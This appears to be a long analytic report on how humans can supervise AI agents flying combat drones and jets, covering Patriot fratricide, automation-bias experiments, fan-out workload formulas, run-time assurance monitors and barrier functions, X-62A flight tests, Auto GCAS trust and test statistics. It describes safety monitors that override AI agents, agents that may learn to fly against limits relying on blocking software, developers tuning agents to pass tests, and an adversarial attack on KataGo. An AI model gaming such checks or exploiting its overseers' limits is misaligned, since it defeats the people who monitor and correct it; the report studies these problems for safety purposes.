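By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven ballistic missile engagements were against friendly aircraft, and he thinks the Army should have expected this. In 1992 he had written a working paper on the dangers of supervising automated air defences, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. A general summed up the Patriot crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had nevertheless given the crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

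Hawley argued that a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules on human control. The Army's board wanted to reprimand the officer who gave the order on 2 April because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The Army has since taught operators to question Patriot's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

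Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, so its crews could have learned exactly which conditions would make it classify a Tornado as a missile. Nobody can give a pilot a list of such conditions for a neural network. But the Patriot crews' problem was mostly target identification, and a strange manoeuvre by an AI won't cause the wrong aircraft to be shot down if a human still approves each shot.

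The identification problem also persists. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the sailors on watch didn't clearly understand which of the ship's identification functions were working.

### Do people simply follow the machine?

Automation bias is relying too much on an automated system, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its good advice. The Patriot crews had orders to trust the system, so their behaviour doesn't show how strong automation bias is in people without such orders.

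In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then got a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

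Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. In the researchers' model, the rate with AI advice was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know just enough to think they understand AI. After AI advice, people who had answered every practice question correctly changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had answered them all incorrectly.

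Some of the advice was correct, so changing an answer to follow it didn't always show bias. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to a machine than of who defers too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all these rounds and the public in 9.0%. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets also changed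 their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, as people with calibrated trust should.

The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures look too high to be aversion alone. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and AI advice should have appeared in four-ninths of them, or about 524. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's initial answer, where keeping a correct answer isn't a rejection of advice.

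Aversion to automation can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under stress.

The cadets' results are encouraging, but they came from a twelve-minute survey in which the advice was often wrong. A pilot who has watched an agent fly well for months may be tempted to trust it too readily. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving an agent may therefore make its supervisors worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

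### How many drones one pilot can supervise

A pilot who directs several drones has to divide the same seconds among them. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, which they called fan-out. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time, IT, is how long the person needs to put it right. As Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write it,

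FO = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can manage alone for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one pilot can supervise 40/10 + 1 = 5 drones. After dealing with the first drone, the pilot has 40 seconds to give the four others 10 seconds each before the first needs attention again.

Each drone takes 10 of every 50 seconds, or 20% of the pilot's time, so five drones leave no time for anything else. Cummings and Mitchell note that people perform much worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time, which would cut the limit to 3.5 drones. A fighter pilot who spends 60% of their time on their own aircraft has enough left for two drones, but supervising both would keep them busy all the time.

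Combat shrinks neglect time because the situation changes faster, and lengthens interaction time because the problems are harder. Drones also have to wait, either because the pilot is busy with another drone or because the pilot hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

| Invented situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
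|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, no waiting | 40 s | 10 s | 0 s | 5 |
| Cruise | 40 s | 10 s | 10 s | 3 |
| Combat, no waiting | 15 s | 15 s | 0 s | 2 |
| Combat | 15 s | 15 s | 10 s | 1.6 |

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention by having 12 people, most of them officers or trainee officers, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Including these delays cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

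The 36% cut came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version recommended changes to the schedule, and people became so absorbed in perfecting it that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest a long veto window doesn't prevent inattention.

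Unfamiliar tactics also reduce fan-out when they make the operator distrust the robot. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who don't trust a robot step in much sooner. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can, and found that the two most common models overestimate fan-out. If the drone in the first example can manage for 40 seconds but its strange turns make the pilot check it after 20, fan-out drops from 5 to 20/10 + 1 = 3. A pilot who wrongly thinks the drone can manage for 80 seconds will leave it in trouble for the last 40.

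Proposals for the US Air Force's drones range from three to eight per crewed fighter, and Trevithick reports that the number it is now considering is unclear. If each interaction takes 10 seconds and no drone has to wait for the pilot, each drone must operate unattended for 20 seconds at a time in a group of three and 70 seconds in a group of eight, even if the pilot does nothing else. However, the formula assumes the drones are independent. Eight drones that coordinate among themselves and take orders as a group might need no more attention than two, though the pilot would be supervising the group's plan rather than each drone's flying.

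Lieutenant General Cropsey warned about this workload on 1 December 2026. He said military operators in general face "a massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming" them, and that directing CCAs in a fast, large-scale fight has to come down to fairly simple decisions. He compared a good interface to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use. Simpler controls would shorten interaction time, but they could also remove the information a pilot needs to tell a good decision from a bad one, and fan-out doesn't measure that loss.

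### Approving objectives and limits in advance

If there isn't time to judge each manoeuvre, people can make the main decisions earlier. Before a fight, a pilot might tell two drones to keep a pair of enemy fighters away from a tanker for ten minutes, stay above 10,000 feet and fire no more than two missiles. The drones then choose their own manoeuvres within those limits, and the pilot has had minutes to think about the decisions that need human judgement.

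Hawley accepts a version of this argument for missile defence. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators can't keep up if they check every engagement, and people on the ground may die because of the delay. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There was often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrived, so in Hawley's view the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war, though no more missiles came.

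The situation may change after the pilot gives an approval. Suppose that in each minute there is a 5% chance of a change that would have made the pilot refuse. The chance that the approval is still good is then about 90% after two minutes (0.95²) and 60% after ten. Renewing approvals more often reduces this risk but takes more of the pilot's time. If each renewal takes 10 seconds per drone, renewing every two minutes takes a third of the pilot's time with four drones and two-thirds with eight. Renewing every ten minutes takes only 13% with eight drones.

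Software could instead cancel an approval if, for example, a friendly aircraft enters the area or the data link fails. This takes almost none of the pilot's attention, but it works only for changes that someone listed beforehand and that the sensors can detect. The Tornado's crew didn't use the British procedures for failed identification equipment because nothing in the cockpit indicated the failure.

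Both Patriot shootdowns involved advance approval. The self-defence rules let the battery fire at anything that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and those criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. On 2 April, an officer gave permission to fire without realising it. An approval therefore has to be narrow, and the person who gives it has to know what the system will do as a result.

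The objection is much stronger for weapons than for manoeuvres. A minimum altitude of 10,000 feet stays sensible through most changes in a fight, but a target that was hostile two minutes ago may have left, and a friendly aircraft may now be in its place. An expired approval is also more dangerous for manoeuvres, because a drone without permission to evade a missile may be destroyed while it waits for the pilot, whereas one without permission to shoot usually just misses a chance to fire. It therefore makes sense to approve manoeuvring for the whole mission and let permission to fire expire quickly.

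Pilots would still have to notice when a mission no longer makes sense. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, problems with drones went unnoticed for longer in sessions with 13 changes of plan than in sessions with 7. A pilot is therefore most likely to miss an outdated approval when the fight keeps changing, which is also when approvals go out of date fastest.

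## Software limits and safety pilots

A pilot can order a drone to stay above 10,000 feet but can't enforce that limit just by watching the drone. A drone in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second, and the pilot may be looking at something else. Engineers can enforce the limit with run-time assurance, which is separate software that monitors the AI agent flying the drone and overrides it before it breaks the limit.

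*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this software sits between the main controller and the aircraft, so one team can design for safety while another designs for performance. The safety team doesn't have to understand the agent's tactics, which helps a lot when the agent is a neural network. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the US Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters there was no path to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Run-time assurance lets people test such an agent anyway, because they need to verify only the software around it.

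### An untrusted agent and a simple backup

The backup is a manoeuvre simple enough for engineers to verify, such as rolling upright and pulling up. Many times a second, a monitor selects whether the aircraft follows the agent's commands or the backup manoeuvre.

1. The agent proposes its next command, such as continuing a dive.
2. The monitor takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and predicts its path if it carried out that command and then flew the backup.
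3. If the path stays within every limit, the agent's command goes to the controls.
4. If the path would break a limit, the monitor sends the backup's command instead.
5. Once the aircraft has enough room again, the monitor returns control to the agent or gives it to a human.

Suppose the limit is a floor of 1,500 metres and the backup is a 5 g pull-up. From the dive described above, the aircraft needs about 240 metres to recover, including the height it loses during the second it takes to roll upright. If the backup took over at 1,800 metres, the aircraft would bottom out at 1,560, so the agent keeps control. Six-tenths of a second later, at 1,740 metres, the backup would only just keep the aircraft above the floor, so the monitor has to switch to it.

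The prediction is only as accurate as the monitor's information. If battle damage has limited the aircraft to 3 g, it needs about 370 metres to recover and will drop 130 metres below the floor unless the monitor accounts for the damage. The backup manoeuvre also has to end somewhere the aircraft can safely stay, which rules out a pull-up into another aircraft.

### The barrier inequality

Switching between two controllers can be abrupt. Engineers can instead change each command only as much as safety requires, using a method that *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out. They define a number h that is positive when the aircraft is inside the limit and zero at the limit itself. The software then allows only commands that satisfy

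dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is how fast h is changing and α is a positive rate constant that the engineers choose. The margin h may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller.

For two aircraft that must stay at least 150 metres apart, h is d − 150, where d is the distance between them in metres. If they are closing at v metres per second, dh/dt is −v, and the inequality becomes

v ≤ α(d − 150)

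With α at 0.5 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance apart | Margin | Highest closing speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 250 m | 125 m/s |
| 300 m | 150 m | 75 m/s |
| 200 m | 50 m | 25 m/s |
| 150 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If two aircraft are 300 metres apart and the agent's command would have them closing at 100 metres per second, the software changes it to the nearest command that keeps the closing speed to 75. If the aircraft always close as fast as the rule allows, their margin halves every 1.4 seconds but never reaches zero.

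The rule can require an aircraft to slow its approach faster than it is able to. Following the rule exactly means reducing the closing speed, v, at a rate of αv. With α at 0.5, that is 62.5 metres per second squared, or more than 6 g, at a closing speed of 125 metres per second. In a head-on pass at 900 knots (463 metres per second), the rule would first intervene at about 1,080 metres and require about 24 g, which no fighter can manage. With α at 0.1, it would intervene at about 4,800 metres and require less than 5 g. Even this is optimistic, because a fighter reduces its closing speed mainly by turning, which takes time to have an effect. A smaller α makes the limit easier to keep but rules out a lot of close-in fighting.

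### Limits tested on a real F-16

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a barrier system called Guardrails that deals with the problem of impossible demands by simulating a backup manoeuvre. Its backup is a level 180-degree turn. The software predicts that turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then mixes the operator's command with the backup's:

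command = (1 − λ) × operator's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest predicted margin and β sets how gradually the software takes over. If β is 0.02 per metre, a value made up for illustration, λ is 0.14 when the margin is 100 metres, 0.67 when it is 20 metres and 1 when it is zero. The operator therefore keeps some control until the predicted margin falls to zero.

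In September 2024, the team tested Guardrails in five flights of the X-62A. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a g-force range of 0.2 to 4. In one test, the pilot kept trying to bank across the boundary while the software held the aircraft parallel to it. In another, the pilot tried to break several limits at once over ten minutes. Guardrails passed all 14 test points. As far as Singletary and colleagues know, nobody had flown this kind of control on a full-size aeroplane before.

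The g-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model assumed. An error that small is harmless for a 4 g comfort limit, but a similar error in a limit that keeps two aircraft apart might not be. When the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth. A stronger backup would have reduced this but left the pilot with less control.

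These flights are good evidence that software can hold an aircraft inside fixed boundaries, but weaker evidence that it can keep an agent away from another aircraft. A human was flying, the model left out wind, and avoiding nearby aircraft was left for future work. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had combined collision avoidance with a reinforcement-learning agent on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation.

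### The X-62A dogfights

The X-62A already had a system of "safety trips" when AI agents first flew it in December 2022. The Test Pilot School had used the aircraft for decades to test experimental flight controls, and the trips were there in case those controls went wrong. The system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school upgraded the aircraft's computers for AI but did not change the trips.

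Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, called a trip "disconcerting". For a moment, Gray said, "things still look like they’re going bad", and then they slowly improve. A safety pilot who takes the controls then might interfere with a recovery that is already working, so the pilot has to trust the trips more than the agent. Gray thought the trips protected the aircraft so well that every AI test was as safe as ordinary F-16 flying.

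The trips keep the aircraft from being overstressed or losing control, but a dogfight also needs rules about other aircraft. The finalists in the 2020 AlphaDogfight simulations routinely broke the 500-foot rule. For the real flights, the team wrote safety algorithms for the agents and sometimes changed the flight-control software within a day. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. According to Breaking Defense, DARPA said in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight.

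Developers can impose a training rule by penalising violations in the reward or by having other software block them. A penalty makes an agent less likely to take a head-on gunshot, while a block prevents it from doing so. If the agent trains without the block and then flies with it, its best tactics may depend on moves it can no longer make. If it trains with the block but isn't penalised for triggering it, it may learn to fly up against the limit and rely on the other software to stop it. Using both a penalty and a block avoids some of these problems.

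The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023. The team began with defensive set-ups and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the pilots could have prevented a collision. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, even the alert pilot in the earlier time budget, who needed 3.4 seconds, would have had to act about 6,000 feet away. At that speed, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have been 1.1 seconds from impact. So in the closest passes, the crews must have relied mainly on the agents' training, the software limits and the human in the other F-16. The record also doesn't include how often the automatic trips activated, and 21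 flights are far too few to prove statistically that an agent is safe.

Officials declined to release the win–loss record, citing national security. Without it, outsiders can't tell how much the training rules hurt the agents' performance. An agent that obeyed every rule but lost most of its fights would still have met the flights' safety goals.

A safety pilot is more useful when things happen slowly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed a proposed test of a neural-network wingman flying in formation with one other aircraft, in good visibility and with every scenario planned in advance. Run-time assurance would prevent collisions, and the aircraft would keep extra distance so that a safety pilot in either one could recover if it failed. At a closing speed of 75 metres per second, an alert pilot would need about 255 metres of extra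 space, which is practical in a formation test but would be very restrictive in a dogfight.

### Have Remy, Have Holidays and VENOM

In the Have Remy flights in late 2025, which Lockheed Martin disclosed in February 2026, agents had the narrower task of evading a simulated missile. Test pilot students first watched the best agents in a simulator, and crews then loaded those agents onto a tablet connected to the X-62A. The crews took off by hand, chose an agent and a simulated missile, and pressed "go". Aerospace America reports that the crew took back control when the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, OJ Sanchez, who runs Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said the aircraft responded "in a tactically appropriate way" without the pilot doing anything.

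During one flight, the agent made a turn at negative g, which the aircraft's limits allowed, and the crew floated out of their seats. Guardrails with the lower limit of 0.2 g used in 2024 would have prevented that turn. The crew would have been more comfortable, but if the turn was the best way to evade a real missile, the limit could have led to the loss of the aircraft. The people who set the limits therefore also decide which unfamiliar tactics the agent may use, possibly before anyone knows whether those tactics work.

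In April 2026, a test programme called Have Holidays put an outside company's agent on the X-62A and evaluated safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within their operators' limits (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). Such rules could help the US Air Force carry out its plan to buy mission software from several companies and update it often. If the limits stay the same when the agent changes, a pilot who relies on a drone to stay in its block of airspace doesn't have to relearn its behaviour after every update.

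The X-62A is one aircraft, so DARPA and the Air Force are converting ordinary F-16s under the VENOM programme. In July 2026, they announced that an AI agent was flying one at Eglin Air Force Base. The modifications had begun two years earlier, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026). A pilot on board can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) reports that the conversion automates the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software.

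The VENOM aircraft will next test several agents at once, and fights beyond visual range, where a safety pilot has more time to use the switch. But flying several AI aircraft together makes it harder to keep them apart. The number of pairs that could collide rises from 6 with four aircraft to 28 with eight, and a safety pilot who switches off one agent can't control the others. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war and whether people can trust it.

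### How F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) provides the longest field record of pilots accepting a machine that takes control. It prevents crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually because they are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot, who can override it at any time.

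Engineers had been working on the collision avoidance system since at least 1983, and it met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021). The designers therefore required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to avoid a collision. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* explains that earlier systems had only issued warnings, which could not help an unconscious pilot and produced false alarms for other pilots.

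To find out when a takeover would annoy pilots, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety so the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The team decided from these flights that the system should act when 1.5 seconds remained to avoid the ground. Pilots said it never took over before they would have pulled up themselves. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as a takeover approaches, so a conscious pilot can see it coming.

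In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. Eleven of them marked on a graph how their trust compared with the system's ability, both at first and at the time of the study. They generally trusted it too little at first and only slightly too little by the time of the study. Most were comfortable with a machine that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. But these pilots had helped to develop the system, so they were likely to think well of it.

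Lyons, Ho and others then followed ordinary F-16 pilots from 2015 to 2018. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises all three years.

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Pilots who had experienced a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied, moderate at best | About 10% |
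| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were unsure of it after early errors, and some units flew with it switched off. The turning point was a video of the system saving a student pilot, which Lyons described as becoming "kind of legendary". Pilots also learned to use the system's arrowheads to predict what it would do, and practised with a version of the recovery that they could trigger themselves. Trust kept rising even after pilots began to complain about a new kind of unnecessary activation, perhaps because they understood its cause and knew a fix was coming.

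About two-thirds of the pilots had still never experienced a takeover by the third year, so their trust must have come largely from practice, videos and other pilots' stories. This is a hopeful sign for pilots who must rely on an agent they have rarely flown with, provided somebody collects good evidence and shows it to them. The studies can't separate the effects of the videos, the training and the system's performance, because all three changed together. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half.

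Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither organisation dates its count, so the total may now be higher.

Trust can also lead pilots to take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots thought the system would change how pilots fly, and one reported flying lower more comfortably because of it. Some worried that the arrowheads would encourage this by showing pilots exactly how close they could get to the ground. Test pilots involved in development generally wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who test aircraft for operational use wanted them on.

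### Why the lesson transfers only in part

Auto GCAS has one purpose, which no pilot disputes. A combat agent has to trade off survival, attack, fuel and the safety of others, and a pilot may disagree with its choices even when it works as intended. Auto GCAS also acts so rarely that most pilots had never seen it activate, whereas an agent flies the aircraft all the time. Test pilots said one reason they trusted Auto GCAS was that it makes the same pull-up that instructors teach, whereas the outside turn in Have Remy was unfamiliar.

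Its successes are also unusually easy to see. If an unconscious pilot is heading for the ground and the aircraft pulls up, everyone who watches the video knows it would otherwise have crashed. It is harder to tell whether an agent's odd turn saved it from a missile, because the missile might have missed anyway.

Auto GCAS resembles the monitor and its backup much more than the agent, so its record is good evidence that pilots can learn to accept software limits, including limits on an agent flying beside them. An air force could earn that acceptance in a similar way, by choosing limits that rarely interfere, showing when one is about to take effect and sharing recordings of real saves. Auditors could also count how often each version of an agent triggers its limits. A rise from 2 per 100 flights to 10 after an update would suggest a change that pilots should be told about.

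The order of the design priorities also matters in combat. When a safety limit trips on the X-62A, the system steadies the aircraft and hands control to a human on board. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has nobody on board to take over, so its backup has to keep flying until the AI agent or a remote pilot can resume control. Straight and level flight is a sensible backup over a test range, but in combat it makes the aircraft an easy target.

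### What limits can't judge

Monitors check quantities that sensors can measure and engineers can write into a formula, such as height, distance and g-force. A drone can stay within all of these limits and still fail its mission. For example, a drone ordered to protect a tanker could chase a decoy 50 miles in the wrong direction, leaving the tanker undefended, while staying above 10,000 feet, keeping well clear of every friendly aircraft and never exceeding 4 g.

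An enemy can also exploit a limit. If a drone has to stay 150 metres from every aircraft, an enemy pilot can drive it out of a good firing position by flying towards it. If it has to stay above 5,000 feet, the enemy can escape by descending to 4,000. Designers could apply the separation rule only to friendly aircraft, but the drone would then have to identify them correctly, which the Patriot crews and the sailors on the Gettysburg failed to do.

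Whether a target is lawful depends on what it is, what it is doing and who is nearby. Software can block shots outside a marked area or without a human's consent, and both limits are worth having. But if the drone's sensors mislabel an airliner inside that area as a bomber and the pilot consents to the shot, neither limit will prevent it.

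## Testing before combat and auditing afterwards

Limits on height and distance would not stop a drone from chasing a decoy and leaving a tanker undefended. A test team can look for that kind of failure before the drone is used in combat, and investigators can study it afterwards. Neither group has to make decisions in seconds, so both can learn a lot about an agent even if they could never have predicted its manoeuvres.

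### Predicting an agent's behaviour or bounding it

Javorsek's 2022 briefing on testing AI for aviation includes a flowchart for deciding whether a system is suitable for flight tests. The flowchart concerns the system's outputs, meaning anything the system does, such as turning or firing.

1. Testers ask whether they can predict every output from the laws of physics, with no errors or only errors that follow a bell curve, on which large ones are extremely rare. If they can, they go ahead and calculate the risk from average outcomes.
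2. If they can't, they ask whether they can bound the outputs with physical certainty. If not, they have to redesign the system or the test until they can.
3. Once they have bounds, they may test. If they can also predict the outputs roughly, they use both the predictions and the bounds to calculate the risk. Otherwise they use only the bounds.

A combat agent doesn't pass the first step, because engineers can use physics to predict how an F-16 responds to its controls, but not how a neural network will move them. The agent's departures from its usual behaviour also may not follow a bell curve. It might stay within 50 metres of the expected path in 999 fights and turn the opposite way in the next.

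The decision to test therefore depends on how much harm the test could do. An unarmed drone over an empty range can't shoot anyone and can fly only as far as its fuel lasts, so the worst outcome is roughly the loss of one drone. Testers can accept that risk without understanding the drone's manoeuvres. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety policies to autonomous systems, because failures of uncrewed systems don't carry the same risk to human life.

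In combat, the drone carries weapons and flies near friendly aircraft, so the bounds that limited harm during testing no longer apply. Software limits remain, but they are less dependable than an empty weapons bay because sensors and code can fail. An agent can therefore be suitable for flight testing before anyone knows how much damage it might do in combat.

### Counting disengagements

Companies that test self-driving cars count the miles between disengagements, the times when a human takes over. Javorsek proposed counting flight hours per disengagement for combat aircraft, across whole squadrons and thousands of hours. The number is easy to collect and shows how often a supervisor felt the need to step in.

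The flaw is that a pilot who misreads a good tactic also disengages. In the earlier example, a pilot new to an agent found 212 of its 1,000 manoeuvres strange, and only 16 of those were faulty. If the pilot disengaged every time, 196 of the disengagements would interrupt sound manoeuvres, and 4 faulty manoeuvres would go uncounted. Once nothing surprised the pilot any more, the number of disengagements would drop to about 21. The agent would appear to have improved tenfold without having changed, while the number of faulty manoeuvres the pilot let through rose from 4 to about 18.

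Developers who want a low count also have a reason to train agents to fly conventionally, whether or not that wins fights.

A better measure would count only the disengagements that prevented harm. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND research report by Kalra and Paddock, notes that car developers analyse each takeover afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. Testers could do the same for an agent in a simulator. They would also need to replay some manoeuvres that nobody interrupted, because missing a fault is also a pilot error. In the example, a random sample of 300 of the 788 uninterrupted manoeuvres would have about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 4 faulty ones.

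### What a clean record proves

An agent that has never failed may simply not have flown enough. Suppose it has an unknown chance p of failing on each sortie, and that sorties are independent. The chance of n sorties without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any p so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

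Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The top row matches the 14 test points that Singletary and colleagues' Guardrails passed on the X-62A. It uses the exact equation because the approximation is slightly off for so few trials. The pilot was deliberately attacking the limits, so the tests weren't random trials and don't establish a failure rate. If they had been random, a system that failed almost one time in five could still have passed all 14. They are better evidence about those particular limits than that number suggests.

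Testers need about 300 sorties without a failure to rule out failure rates above 1%, or about 470 in total if one sortie fails.

Javorsek also cited the 275 million miles that a self-driving car would have to drive to prove itself as trustworthy as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock got this figure from the same calculation. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, and 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure their death rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is low enough.

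Car companies can now collect data on this scale. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week, so it should have passed 275 million by early July. Its published comparisons with human drivers rely on events more common than deaths, such as crashes in which an airbag goes off. By Kalra and Paddock's method, about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

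Air forces could take a shortcut by counting breaches of the 500-foot separation rule instead of collisions. This would work only if breaches predict collisions well. It's harder to find a similarly common warning sign for bad tactics.

Air forces won't soon have as much operating data as Waymo. An air force with 150 drones that each fly twice a week would need 100 weeks to fly 30,000 sorties. If it retrained the agent every month, no version would fly more than about 1,300 sorties, enough to rule out failure rates above 0.23%.

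### Opponents who adapt and agents that change

The 3/n rule assumes that every test is an independent sample of the conditions the agent will meet in service. Three hundred sorties against one opponent in good weather do not meet this assumption, because they mostly repeat the same test.

Testers who rely on random trials assume that situations will come up about as often in combat as in the trials, but enemies deliberately seek out the situations in which an agent fails. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 leads an agent into a trap. In random testing it fails once in 10,000 fights, and testers may reasonably call it reliable. An enemy who discovers the trap will set it in every fight. Something similar happened to the Go program KataGo when researchers trained an attacker against it.

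Retraining also weakens the evidence from earlier tests, because the new agent isn't the one that flew them. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, warns that the same training inputs can produce different models on different runs. Old results still have some value if the new version behaves much like the old one, which testers can check by rerunning every earlier scenario in simulation. But even if the two versions agree in 99% of those scenarios, the new one could introduce a failure in the remaining 1%.

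The manual also requires an independent set of test data that the developers never see. For a combat agent, the equivalent would be opponents and scenarios that only the testers know. Otherwise the developers may keep adjusting the agent until it passes, without making it any better against an opponent it hasn't met.

However, the manual as issued in December 2024 doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, the usual way of training agents to fly combat aircraft. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and is due to be updated when test procedures for other methods mature. The department was buying combat aircraft while its main operational testing manual for AI had this gap.

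The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier stages of testing and has a broader scope. It warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It adds that removing the operator's continuous control shifts responsibility for safety towards designers, developers and testers. Its recommended methods include adversarial testing, automated searches for unusual behaviour, and further tests after the military accepts a system.

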